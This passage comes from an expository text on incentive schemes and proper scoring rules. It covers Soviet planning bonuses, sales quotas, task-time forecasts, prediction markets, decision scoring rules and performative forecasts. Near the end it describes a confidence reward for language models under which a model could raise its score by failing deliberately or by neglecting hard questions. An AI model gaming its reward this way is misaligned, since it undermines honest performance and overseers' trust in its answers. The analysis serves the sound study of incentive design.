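The payment rule has to match the statistic the agent is asked to declare, such as a mean or a median. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset and compared a statistician, who always forecast its true mean, with a pessimist, who always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median in this simulation was less than half the mean. Forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, and the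 statistician's average squared error was 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist.

Osband and Reichelstein (1985), in *Information-eliciting compensation schemes*, studied the general problem of paying an expert to reveal a feature of her beliefs. Statisticians now call a feature *elicitable* if some payment makes the true value her only best report. Not every feature is elicitable, because if the same report is best under two beliefs, it is also best under any mixture of them. Her expected payment under the mixture is a weighted average of her expected payments under the two beliefs. This rules out the variance, the usual measure of how irregular an outcome is. A worker who is certain to take four hours and one who is certain to take eight both have a variance of zero, but a worker who is equally likely to take either has a variance of four. To learn the variance, the principal must ask for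 more, such as the mean and the mean of the square. Gneiting gives an example from finance of another feature that is not elicitable, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

### The new Soviet incentive model

Soviet planners used to set each factory's output target in consultation with its manager and pay him a bonus for beating it, which gave him a reason to understate what the factory could produce. The planners could have dropped targets and paid for output alone, but other factories needed to know in advance what they would receive. A reform that began in 1971 let the manager choose his own target and made his bonus depend on it. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the formula in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

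The planners first announce a tentative target y₀ and a bonus B₀ for meeting it. The manager then declares his own target y, and the factory eventually produces x. He receives

B₀ + β(y − y₀) + α(x − y) if x is at least y,

B₀ + β(y − y₀) − γ(y − x) if x is less than y.

He earns β for each unit he promises and α for each unit beyond his promise, and he loses γ for each unit of shortfall. (Here α is only a rate per unit, whereas in earlier sections it was the size of the whole reward.) The scheme requires 0 < α < β < γ, and the official instructions put α at least 30% below β and γ at least 30% above it.

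A manager who knows exactly what he will produce declares that amount. If he is unsure, he has to decide whether to add one more unit to his target. If the factory turns out to produce the unit, he gains β − α, because he is paid for it as promised output instead of surplus. If the factory doesn't produce it, he loses γ − β, because he earns β for the promise and then pays γ for the shortfall. Write F for the chance that he misses the target. He keeps raising it until the expected gain and loss are equal:

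(1 − F)(β − α) = F(γ − β), so F = (β − α)/(γ − α).

His best target is therefore the quantile that he will miss with this probability. Raising α or γ makes him more cautious, and raising β makes him more ambitious.

Suppose output is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 units, and let α = 7 and β = 10. The table shows his expected bonus for two values of γ, leaving out the constant B₀ − βy₀.

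| Declared target | Chance of missing it | Expected bonus, γ = 13 | Expected bonus, γ = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 940 | 940 |
| 88 | 20% | 959 | 952 |
| 100 | 50% | 970 | 925 |
| 110 | 75% | 963 | 861 |

With γ = 13 the formula gives 3/6, so he declares the median, 100. With γ = 22 it gives 3/15, so he declares 88, which he will fall short of one year in five. The planners know the coefficients, so they can tell which quantile he is declaring.

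Leaving out the constant, the same bonus is βx minus a penalty of β − α for each unit by which output exceeds the target and γ − β for each unit by which it falls short. So the manager earns a piece rate on his output, whatever target he declared, and pays a separate penalty for his forecasting error. Gneiting reports that payments for a quantile must have this two-sided form, apart from changes to the scale on which the error is measured and amounts that depend only on the outcome. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that all such payments are mixtures of very simple ones, and the manager's decision about a single unit is one of these simple cases.

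The planners can choose which quantile the manager declares. Weitzman recommends setting β in proportion to the value of a unit that other factories were told to expect, α to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ to the loss from falling one unit short. A steelworks or a mine would then face a high γ, because a shortage there holds up production elsewhere, and its manager would declare a target he could nearly always meet. Weitzman found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.

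If the manager dislikes risk, he declares less than the formula implies, because a shortfall hurts him most when his bonus is already low. Planners who don't know how much he dislikes risk can conclude only that his probability of missing the target is at most (β − α)/(γ − α).

### Effort, and next year's target

So far the manager has had no control over output. Weitzman next supposes that he can raise it through extra effort, with a disutility of γ′ per unit. If γ′ is at least γ, he gains nothing by working harder to avoid the penalty, so nothing changes. If γ′ lies between β and γ, he makes up any shortfall through extra effort. Each unit he makes up brings him a disutility of γ′ instead of a penalty of γ, so γ′ replaces γ in his calculation.

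With α = 7, β = 10, γ = 22 and γ′ = 14, he declares about 97, the level that ordinary effort would miss with probability 3/7. In 43% of years he works harder to reach it, and in the others he exceeds it without extra effort. The target is higher than before, and he never misses it.

This target is still self-fulfilling, although the chance of missing it has fallen from 20% to zero. His effort brings output to exactly 97 in 43% of years, and output is never lower, so 97 is the 20% quantile of his actual output.

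Each unit of output above the target earns him α, so in a single year he never gains by holding output back. He can gain by doing so if good results make next year's terms worse. The bonus formula subtracts β for each unit of the tentative target y₀. Suppose each extra unit this year raises next year's y₀ by 0.9, while B₀ stays the same. A surplus unit then earns him 7 this year but reduces next year's bonus by 9, so he stops at his target.

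He also lowers the target. A promised unit is now worth 10 − 9 = 1 to him if he produces it, while promising a unit he can't produce still costs him 12. With γ = 22 and no extra effort, his best target is about 83, the level he will miss with probability 1/13. In twelve years out of thirteen he produces exactly what he declared, although the factory could have averaged 100. If next year's target rose by less than 0.7 for each unit, he would deliver everything he could and declare 88, as before.

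Economists call this the ratchet effect. The reform tried to weaken it by fixing the coefficients and tentative targets for five years at a time. Weitzman left the effect out of his formal analysis, but a comment on his article, *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), began to analyse it with a two-period model in which planners adjust the tentative target to past performance. Lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business attribute the scheme's failure in practice to the ratchet effect. That fits the arithmetic, but lecture slides are weak evidence. Weitzman wrote while the reform was still spreading and had only sporadic reports, some of them about enterprises that struggled to understand the procedure.

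### Sales forecasts at IBM Brazil

Companies have a similar problem with their salespeople. A fair quota depends on how promising a territory is, and often only the salesperson knows that. If her forecast sets her quota, she will forecast low. But Scheele reports in *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* that the forecasts sales staff send to production planners are often systematically too high, and names incentive systems as one possible reason.

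In 1978 Gonik described a remedy he had put into practice at IBM's Brazilian operations. Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, reports that, by Gonik's account, it worked there. Chen writes the scheme as a salary plus the same three rates as the Soviet bonus: β for each unit forecast, α for each unit above the forecast, and a deduction of γ for each unit below it.

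Chen's salesperson learns the state of her market, then chooses her forecast and her effort together, before she sees the random part of sales. Because she chooses both at once, she can work hard enough to sell one more unit and raise her forecast by one, which leaves her forecasting error unchanged and earns her β more. Her effort therefore depends only on β, however good or bad the market is. The Soviet manager, by contrast, waits to see how the year is going and works harder only if he would otherwise miss his target.

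Her forecast is the sum of her effort, the state of the market and a fixed margin for risk. The firm can work out the effort and the margin, so it can infer the state of the market from her forecast. If she forecasts 120 in a good market and 100 in a bad one, the difference of 20 comes entirely from the market, and the firm can plan production accordingly.

Constant effort is also the scheme's weakness. Chen compared it numerically with a menu of two contracts, each with its own salary and commission rate. The salesperson's choice reveals the market, and the firm can attach a higher commission to the contract meant for a good market, so under the best menu she works harder in a good market than in a bad one. The menu gave the firm a higher expected profit than Gonik's scheme, apparently because Gonik's scheme can't vary effort. But the firm in Chen's comparison wants profit, and a company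 that mainly wants a sales figure from each territory may still prefer to ask for one.

### Paying for an accurate average

Leonard Savage worked out in 1971 which payments elicit a mean. For an actual outcome x and a forecast y, every differentiable payment of this kind has the form

S = f(x) + G(y) + (x − y)G′(y),

where G is convex and f can be any function with a finite expected value. The last two terms are the height at x of the tangent to G at y, as in the drawing from the opening section, but the horizontal axis now shows hours or tonnes instead of a probability. For the same reason as there, the forecaster does best by declaring the mean she expects, and if G is strictly convex, no other forecast does as well. The term f(x) depends only on the outcome, so it has no effect on her honesty.

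The term does affect how she works. Bacon and colleagues use it to stop the slow bug fixer from the opening section. If x is the time she takes, her score changes by f′(x) + G′(y) for each additional hour, so she never gains by delay if

f′(x) + G′(y) ≤ 0 for all x and y.

Suppose a job takes 4 or 8 hours at best effort, with equal chance, and the company never allows more than 10. Let x be the hours the job takes and y the agent's forecast. The penalty −(x − y)² has Savage's form, with G(y) = y² and f(x) = −x². It breaks the best-effort condition because its derivative in x, −2x + 2y, is positive whenever x is below y, so an agent who could finish sooner than she forecast raises her score by slowing down. The alternative −20x + 2xy − y² has the same G but f(x) = −20x. Each extra hour changes this score by −20 + 2y, which is never positive for forecasts up to 10 hours.

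| What the worker does | Expected score, −(x − y)² | Expected score, −20x + 2xy − y² |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes as soon as she can, declares 6 | −4 | −84 |
| Always takes 8 hours, declares 8 | 0 | −96 |
| Always takes 10 hours, declares 10 | 0 | −100 |

Under the squared penalty, the honest forecast of 6 isn't self-fulfilling, because if she declares 6 and the job turns out to be easy, she waits until the sixth hour, which raises her average to 7. Only declarations between 8 and 10 are self-fulfilling, and all of them give her a perfect score. Under the second rule, she finishes as soon as she can whatever she declared, so 6 is the only self-fulfilling declaration. It is also her best forecast, since declaring 5 or 7 would lower her expected score from −84 to −85.

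The two rules also reward different behavior. Under the squared penalty, an honest worker's expected score is minus the variance of her completion time, so she wants her times to be consistent. Under the second rule, her expected score is −20m + m², where m is her average time. Consistency doesn't affect this score, but lowering her average raises it whenever that average is at most 10 hours.

To choose the 20, the company must know the longest time a job could take. If jobs could take 15 hours, a worker who had declared 12 would gain 4 points for every hour of delay. Bacon and colleagues also assume that she doesn't mind working quickly, or that her pay and promotion prospects already encourage it. Suppose instead that she needs at least 10 points to make saving an hour worth the effort. At a forecast of 6, she loses only 8 points for each hour of delay, so she slows down. Replacing −20x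 with −30x would raise the penalty to 18 points an hour without affecting her honesty.

### When a manager makes the forecast

The full model of Bacon and colleagues has both a worker and a manager, each of whom knows something about how long the job should take. The worker talks to the manager, the manager submits the forecast, and the worker does the job. Both receive scores. The scoring system should have four properties:

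- The worker shares what she knows with the manager.
- The manager reports the mean completion time under best effort, given everything he has learned.
- The worker finishes as soon as she can, whatever the forecast.
- The two can't raise their combined expected score by agreeing to do anything else.

A simple pair of scores has the second and third properties but not the others. The worker gets 2y − x and the manager gets −(x − y)². The worker loses a point for every hour she takes, so she hurries once the forecast is fixed. But she gains two points for every hour added to the forecast, so she won't tell the manager that a job looks easy. If both are honest on the 4-or-8-hour job, she averages 6 points and he averages −4. If they agree that he will forecast 10 hours and she will take 10, she gets 10 and he gets 0, and the company waits four hours longer on average.

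Bacon and colleagues prove that a system has all four properties exactly when both scores have Savage's form and neither the worker's score nor the combined score ever rises with the time taken. Giving both people the score −20x + 2xy − y² satisfies these conditions.

The combined score has to be checked even when the worker's own score is sound. Suppose the worker's score is −20x + 2xy − y² and the manager's is −(x − y)², where x is the hours she takes and y is his forecast. A job takes 6 hours with a 25% chance and 10 hours otherwise, so its mean is 9. If she works honestly and he forecasts 9, she averages −99 and he averages −3, for a total of −102. If she always takes 10 hours and he forecasts 10, the total is −100, so they can both gain by colluding if he compensates her for the point she loses. Doubling the penalty on her time to −40x removes the gain, since the total is then −282 for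 honest work and −300 for collusion.

The problem came from a system at IBM. From 2009, project managers used a form called a Blue Sheet to predict the effort each software task would need, and the form also recorded the actual completion time. IBM used these records to score workers and managers, and recognized the top scorers. Bacon and colleagues found that the scoring had none of the four properties, and that the data contained some evidence of collusion. They couldn't draw firm conclusions because employees had reported much of the information themselves.

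### Splitting a job into parts

A worker who can divide a job into parts and forecast each one may do so only to collect more scores. Adding 200 to the score −20x + 2xy − y² keeps it from being negative. This matters when tasks follow one another, because a worker who loses points on every task can lose fewer per day by working slowly. But if a job has two independent halves that each take 2 or 4 hours with equal chance, one forecast for the whole job earns her 116 points on average, while two separate forecasts earn her 298 in total. Bacon and colleagues prove that if scores are never negative and reward best effort, she always splits a job with two independent halves, even though finishing the first half teaches her nothing about the second.

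Their remedy is to add a smaller constant, C, to each forecast's score and pay a separate bonus for finishing the whole job. Whether the worker splits the job can then depend on whether she learns something. Let r be the chance that the second half is bound to take as long as the first, and suppose the halves are otherwise independent. In this example, splitting gains her C − 18 + r². If C is 17.5, she splits when r is above about 0.71, which means that the time the first half takes is a good guide to the time the second will take.

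The range for C is narrow here, because she never splits when C is below 17 and always splits when it is above 18. These limits depend on how long the halves take, which the company doesn't know. Bacon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with three-part jobs. Splitting was more common when the parts were more closely related or C was larger, and average scores rose with C.

They leave open how a worker could revise a forecast while she works. If the company averaged the scores of all her forecasts, she could submit many just before finishing, when she already knows the answer. If it asked for a new forecast at fixed intervals, she might slow down to fit in another one.

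## Rewards that secure both an honest forecast and a good action

If a principal pays only for accuracy, the agent will forecast her action accurately, but she may choose that action because it is easy to forecast. The slow bug fixer and the photographer who always works at night both forecast perfectly. To get useful work as well, the principal has to reward good actions more than bad ones without giving the agent a reason to misstate what she will do.

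The conflict is easy to see in prediction markets, where people bet on events that some of them can bring about.

### Betting on an event that one controls

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance gains on average by buying at any price below 60 cents. This is why *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes the market price as an approximate consensus forecast. But a trader who can cause the event doesn't need to forecast it, because she can buy the contract and then bring the event about.

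On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly earnings call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People on the betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket had wagered on which words would come up during the call. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) describes this as an $84,000 market. According to DL News, Armstrong said he had been "tracking the prediction market" about the call. He could settle the bets without holding any contracts, and a speaker who held some could have done the same for profit.

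Judged by accuracy alone, nothing went wrong. Once he had spoken, a price of $1 for each of those words was exactly right.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* argues that people seldom manipulate events for such gains, because prediction markets usually hold far less money than stock markets. It makes an exception for events that are much easier to influence than a company's share price. That exception covers the words said at the end of a call, since a speaker can easily add a list of them. The post also recommends that investigators be able to obtain trading records if they suspect a crime. This would deter a trader who has to break the law to win, but not one who can win just by saying a word such as "Web3" on a call.

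Markets can also reward people for doing damage. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives two examples. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on whether it will release a product successfully could encourage sabotage.

A saboteur's gain depends on the market's existing forecast. Many markets use a *market scoring rule*, a design by the economist Robin Hanson that turns a scoring rule into a market. The market always displays a probability, and any trader may replace it with her own. When the outcome is known, she pays the score of the probability she replaced and receives the score of her own.

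Suppose a market using the quadratic rule puts the chance of a successful release at 70%. An engineer who ensures success and moves the probability to 100% pays 0.82 and receives 1, a gain of 0.18. If she sabotages the release and moves the probability to 0%, she pays 0.02 and receives 1, a gain of 0.98. The market rewards her for information that changes the forecast, and failure changes it more because the forecast already favored success. A company that expects its projects to succeed therefore offers its engineers more for sabotaging them than for completing them.

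### Rules that never pay for harm

Shi and colleagues call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives nobody an incentive to take an action that lowers the principal's expected utility. They characterize all the proper scoring rules with this property.

With two outcomes, success and failure, the condition is that the agent must receive at least as much for success as for failure, whatever she has declared. Otherwise, after at least one possible declaration, she would prefer the project to fail. In the drawing of G from the opening section, which has the probability of success on the horizontal axis, this means every tangent must be level or slope upwards, so the honest expected score never falls as success becomes more likely.

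The quadratic rule violates this condition, because an engineer who has declared failure certain receives 1 for failure and −1 for success. Adding a bonus of 2 for success fixes this by making the two payments equal in this extreme case. A smaller bonus would not be enough. With a bonus of 1.5, for example, she would still receive only 0.5 for success and 1 for failure. The bonus doesn't change her best declaration, because it depends only on the outcome.

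If the company also subtracts 1 whatever happens, an engineer who declares a chance π of success receives 4π − 2π² for success and −2π² for failure. If she declares honestly, her expected score is 2π². An honest engineer whose project has a 70% chance of success expects 0.98 if she leaves it alone, 2 if she makes success certain and 0 if she wrecks it.

This protection is expensive for a principal who consults many people. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n agents, any principal-aligned mechanism costs in the worst case on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned. The comparison is fair only if both mechanisms give each agent a real reason to report carefully. In an erratum of the same year, they say that a mechanism gives an agent an incentive of c if, for any fixed report she might make without thinking, there is some belief under which honesty would earn her at least c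 more on average.

An example with two outcomes shows where the factor of n comes from. Under the quadratic rule, the safest report for an agent who hasn't thought about the question is 50%. If thinking would have made her certain of the outcome, she earns 0.5 less by reporting 50%, so the rule gives her an incentive of 0.5 to think. A market scoring rule gives every trader this incentive, but each trader pays the previous one's score. The principal's net payment is therefore the last trader's score minus the score of the starting forecast. If the market starts at 50%, he loses at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, however many people trade. Chen and Pennock give the corresponding limit for the logarithmic rule as b ln m, where m is the number of outcomes and b sets the size of the payments.

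Suppose the principal requires alignment. An agent who is sure of failure will take part only if she expects at least zero. Declaring failure certain must therefore pay her at least zero if the project fails, and alignment guarantees at least as much if it succeeds. So this declaration never loses her money, whatever she believes. For an honest forecast to earn 0.5 more in expectation under some belief, its expected score must be at least 0.5 under that belief. Under an aligned rule, the honest expected score is highest when success is certain, so every agent who correctly declares success certain must receive at least 0.5. With a hundred agents, the principal may have to pay 50 or more, compared with at most 0.5 in the market.

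The market costs the principal little because the traders pay one another. When one trader gains from success, another usually loses and would prefer failure. An aligned mechanism has to make everyone gain from success, and only the principal can pay for that.

Shi and colleagues also study principals whose utility is uncertain and agents who can take only some actions. They find a richer set of aligned rules in these cases, but a similar overpayment.

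### Recommending an action and forecasting its result

An adviser can cause a bad outcome simply by recommending the wrong action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a firm that asks an expert which of several actions to take and what will happen if it takes that action. The firm follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the expert by a formula that depends on the forecast and the outcome. It never finds out what the other actions would have produced, so it can't base the payment on a comparison with them.

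Since the firm always does what she recommends, the expert in effect chooses the action. Unlike the photographer, she has no preference among the actions apart from her pay. The formula for her pay, called a decision scoring rule, is proper if recommending an action that is best for the firm and forecasting its result honestly earns her the most possible on average.

A firm is choosing between two product launches. Launch A will certainly make a profit of 5 million. Launch B is equally likely to make nothing or 12 million, so the firm prefers it for its average profit of 6 million. If the firm pays an expert for her forecast by the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns her 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so she recommends A. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to m equally likely outcomes and another action certainly leads to a bad one. The quadratic rule pays an average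 of 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the other.

The firm could add a share of the profit to the quadratic score. B makes 1 million more on average but earns the expert 0.5 less for accuracy, so the expert will recommend B if the share is more than 0.5 per million. But if B made either nothing or 10.4 million, its advantage would shrink to 0.2 million and the share would have to exceed 2.5. However large the share, if two launches are close enough in average profit, the expert will recommend the more predictable one even if it makes less.

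### Why only the expected utility can matter

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no decision scoring rule avoids this problem. A proper rule can strictly reward the expert for recommending a good action and for honestly forecasting its expected utility, but not for honestly forecasting anything else about the distribution of its results.

This is because two actions with the same expected utility must earn her the same expected score for an honest forecast. Suppose the first earned more than the second. The firm might also have a slightly improved version of the second, with a little probability moved from a low profit to a high one. If the improvement were small enough, the first action would still earn her more, and she would recommend it even though it was worse for the firm. So her expected score for an honest forecast can depend on the distribution only through its expected utility.

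The payments for each declaration follow from the tangent construction. The honest expected score is the same for all forecasts with an expected profit of 6 million. A tangent that touches the score curve at one of these forecasts must also be level across them, because if it sloped, it would rise above the curve on one side. An expert whose true distribution averages 6 million therefore expects the same payment whichever of these forecasts she submits. The firm can't give her a financial reason to choose between "nothing or 12 million" and "certainly 6 million".

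This also fixes how the payment varies with the profit the firm actually makes. A certain profit of 10 million has the same average as an even chance of nothing or 20 million. For any given declaration, the two must bring the expert the same expected payment, so what she gets for a profit of 10 million must be halfway between what she gets for nothing and for 20 million. The same is true of every other combination with equal averages. Her payment must therefore be a straight-line function of realized utility,

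payment = a + b × utility,

where a and b can depend on her declaration. Mathematicians call this an affine function. The slope b can't be negative, or she would try to make the firm's utility as low as possible.

(The proof leaves room for exceptions at the edges. For instance, the firm can fine an expert who declared an outcome impossible if it then happens, because an honest expert never pays the fine.)

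The principal can't learn the variance of an outcome here by asking for the mean and the mean of the square, as in the previous section, because paying for the second number would make the expert prefer some actions to others with the same expected utility. The same restriction applies to an engineer who makes no recommendation but can change a project's odds however she likes, since she is also choosing between distributions. The bug fixer of Bacon and colleagues could only delay, so her score could include a curved function of the time she took. With such a score, an expert who could choose between a steadier and a riskier project would choose the level of risk that raised her expected score.

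The firm can still pay for forecasts of events that the recommendation doesn't affect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's full model, the firm receives private evidence before it acts, such as the result of a market survey, and the expert submits a recommendation for each possible result. The firm can reward her forecast of the survey result with the quadratic rule because, like a meteorologist, she can't influence what she is forecasting.

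### Selling shares at a rising price

The simplest proper scheme gives the expert a fixed share of the firm's utility. She then recommends the best action, but her forecast doesn't affect her pay, so she has no incentive to make it honest. Rewarding an honest forecast as well requires a share that grows with the expected utility she reports.

The simplest rule of this kind pays

my − m²/2,

where m is the mean she reports and y is the utility the firm realizes. If the true mean is μ, she expects mμ − m²/2, which is greatest when m equals μ and is then worth μ²/2. An error of d in either direction costs her d²/2. Because μ²/2 rises with μ when μ is positive, she also does best by recommending the action with the highest mean.

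The table compares three payments for the two launches. Profits are in millions of dollars, and we can assume the expert's payment is in thousands.

| Payment | Launch A, honest forecast | Launch B, honest forecast | She recommends | Effect of the forecast on her pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rule on the outcome | 1 | 0.5 | A | Rewards the true distribution |
| One tenth of the profit | 0.5 | 0.6 | B | None |
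| my − m²/2 | 12.5 | 18 | B | Rewards the true mean |

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rules as a sale of shares, each of which pays the expert $1 for every unit of utility the firm obtains. The price starts at zero and rises steadily, so once she holds q shares, the next small fraction costs $q per share. Buying m shares therefore costs m²/2 in total and pays m times the firm's utility. She keeps buying until the price reaches what she thinks a share is worth. If she expects the firm's utility to be 6, she stops at 6 shares. If she stopped at 4, she would miss shares that cost less than they are worth, and if she went on to 8, she would overpay for the last two. Either mistake would lower her expected net payment from $18 to $16.

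The number of shares she buys therefore reveals the profit she expects, and owning them gives her a reason to make that profit large. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper decision scoring rule is equivalent to such a sale. The firm can choose how fast the price rises and can give her some shares or money at the start, but it must offer the same prices whichever action she recommends.

The formula my − m²/2 works only if expected utilities are positive. Suppose the expert could recommend a third launch with an expected loss of 10. She would report −10 and expect to receive 50, far more than for launch B. A negative report amounts to short-selling (selling shares she doesn't own), so she earns more when the firm loses more. The firm can prevent this by setting the utility of the worst possible result to zero, so that no honest report is negative.

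The rule also depends on the expert's attitude to risk. If she recommends B, she receives 54 if it succeeds and loses 18 if it makes no profit, whereas recommending A earns her a certain 12.5. A cautious expert may well recommend A to make her own income predictable. The firm could add a constant to keep her payment from falling below zero, but it can narrow the gap between 54 and −18 only by giving her fewer shares.

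### Several experts

These limits still apply when the firm consults several experts and any one of them might still change the firm's decision. In particular, the firm can't let any expert short-sell its project, although ordinary markets let traders bet in either direction.

The firm also can't pay experts for how far they change its beliefs, as a prediction market does. Suppose one expert discovers that the firm should switch launches, which raises its expected profit from 4 million to 6 million. Another confirms that the launch the firm had already chosen has an expected profit of 6 million. If the firm uses the same rule for both experts and they have the same beliefs about everything else, Oesterheld and Conitzer's result implies that it must pay them the same on average. A strictly proper rule therefore gives a positive expected reward even to experts who turn out to know nothing useful.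 Shi and colleagues found a similar overpayment, which also arises because everyone must hold a stake in success.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the firm can still favour better-informed experts by estimating in advance how much each expert's information will be worth. It would then offer more shares to experts with more valuable information, and none to an expert whose information has no value.

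The firm has more freedom in how it pays one expert when another expert determines the decision. Suppose the first expert sometimes knows for certain which action is best, and the firm always follows him when he does. The second expert can't affect the decision on those occasions, so the firm can pay her by the quadratic rule for forecasting the whole distribution of results. When the first expert isn't certain, the firm has to go back to paying her in shares.

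### When the best action wins by a known margin

The impossibility result relies on pairs of actions that are almost equally good. If the firm knows that such pairs don't arise, it can elicit the full distribution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* treats honest forecasting and agreement with the principal's utility as separate requirements and proposes a way to meet both. The principal pays the expert according to the utility obtained, plus a strictly proper scoring rule on a suitably small scale.

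The right scale follows from comparing the two parts of the payment. Write Δ for the smallest amount by which the best action beats any other in expected utility, and let the firm pay

utility + ε × quadratic score.

With m possible outcomes, an honest forecast has an expected quadratic score between 1/m and 1. An expert can therefore gain at most ε(1 − 1/m) in accuracy reward by recommending a more predictable action. If this is less than Δ, she always recommends the best action. Since her recommendation is then settled, any positive ε makes the true distribution her single best forecast.

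For the two launches, profits can be 0, 5 or 12 million, so an honest forecast's average score is between 1/3 and 1. Since these averages differ by at most 2/3 and B earns 1 million more on average, any ε below 1.5 is safe. With ε = 1.4, the expert expects 6 + 0.7 = 6.7 for B and 5 + 1.4 = 6.4 for A, so she recommends B. She would also lose money by describing B as a certain profit of 6 million, which she would not under the share rule.

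But she has little incentive to describe the project precisely. If the payments are in thousands of dollars, she expects $6,700 for an honest report on B. Reporting 60% and 40% instead of even chances would lower that by $28. Multiplying all the payments by ten would raise the loss to $280 without changing which project she would recommend, but the firm would also pay ten times as much for the project's success.

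A firm will rarely know Δ. The method still has some value without it, because the expert never recommends an action that is worse than the best by more than ε(1 − 1/m). With ε = 0.03 and three outcomes, the firm could lose at most $20,000 of expected profit by following her. This limit is like the one on the photographer's loss of gross utility, but it applies to the principal's utility. The firm can make the possible loss as small as it likes, but doing so proportionally weakens the reward for an accurate distribution.

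### Two outcomes: daylight photographs and correct answers

The conflict between a full forecast and a good action disappears when there are only two outcomes and the principal prefers one of them. If a project can only succeed or fail, its chance of success determines both its expected utility and its whole distribution over outcomes. Actions with the same expected utility are therefore equally predictable, and a rule that elicits the mean also elicits the full forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer credit Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with the first study of decision scoring rules, in 2010, which covered this case.

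Suppose the photographer's employer can use only daylight pictures. Let y be 1 if she goes by day and 0 if she goes at night, and let q be the probability she declares of going by day. He pays her K(2qy − q²), which is 2K times (my − m²/2) with m = q. Whatever she declares, she earns 2Kq more by going by day than by going at night. This difference is never negative, so the payment can encourage her to go by day but never discourage her from it.

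That removes the worst of her self-fulfilling declarations, "always night", which can come true under the ordinary quadratic rule once the reward is large enough. Here, if she declares no chance of day, she receives no reward for either action. She would then go by day on a sunny morning, because daylight is worth 10 to her and night is worth nothing, so "always night" is not self-fulfilling at any K.

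Her expected score for an honest forecast is now Kp², where p is her chance of going by day. Working at night only when it rains brings her 8.8 + 0.81K, and always going by day brings her 8 + K, so she always goes by day when K exceeds about 4.2. The employer gets an accurate forecast at every K, and above this level he also gets a daylight picture every time.

Damani and colleagues used the same formula to train language models to state a confidence along with each answer. Their reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Since c² equals c, this simplifies to 2qc − q², which is again twice my − m²/2. The model in effect buys 2q shares in its own answer for a total price of q².

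The share interpretation explains why the size and shape of the accuracy penalty matter so much. For each stated confidence, the table gives the extra reward for being right instead of wrong, which is the number of shares the model holds in its answer.

| Stated confidence | Squared penalty | Squared penalty, doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.20 |
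| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.20 |

Every negative number is a short sale. A model that has stated a confidence of 10% under the logarithmic penalty scores 1.20 more if its answer is wrong than if it is right, so it can raise its score by failing deliberately. The squared penalty at its original size is the largest squared penalty that avoids short sales, since it leaves zero shares at zero confidence.

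Shrinking the logarithmic penalty never removes the short sales completely. But if the penalty is cut to a tenth of its size, deliberate failure beats an answer only when that answer has less than about a 0.012% chance of being right. A developer who preferred the logarithmic rule for other reasons could probably tolerate that.

The squared penalty never rewards a worse answer, and it barely reduced accuracy in Damani and colleagues' experiment. But it can distort how an agent divides limited effort between questions, because an answer with a chance p of being right has an expected reward of p². Suppose the agent can raise its chance of answering correctly by ten percentage points, either from 20% on one question or from 80% on another. Both improvements add equally to the expected number of correct answers, but the first adds 0.05 to the expected reward and the second adds 0.17, because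 the agent holds more shares in the answer it already trusts. The agent would therefore neglect the harder question.

A smaller penalty reduces this bias. If the squared penalty is a tenth as large, the two improvements are worth 0.095 and 0.107, nearly the same. But the reward for stating the right confidence also falls to a tenth of its size, so a principal who cares about the hard questions has to accept a weaker incentive for honest forecasts.

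## When the forecast changes what other people do

The agents in the earlier sections changed the outcome by acting or by recommending an action. A forecaster can also change it by publishing a forecast that other people act on. If a newspaper announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank becomes more likely to fail. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*. The forecaster doesn't choose how the depositors respond, even if she knows exactly what they will do.

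Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) its probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. Such a p, called a *fixed point* of f, is the counterpart of a self-fulfilling declaration.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. In their example, readers respond so that

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

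which makes forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all accurate. Other forecasts miss. After a forecast of 50%, for instance, the chance of a run is 47.6%.

If the response changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one fixed point always exists, but an abrupt response may leave none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. The government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many, so the forecaster is wrong whatever she publishes.

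Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate once published, but a strictly proper rule need not lead the forecaster to choose any of them. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score is 0.82 if she publishes 10% or 90%, and 0.52 if she publishes 60%. The rule therefore gives her no reason to prefer 10%, after which the bank would probably survive, to 90%, after which it would probably fail. Her expected score is highest, at 0.892, if she announces that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to 94.6%.

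### Trading accuracy for predictability

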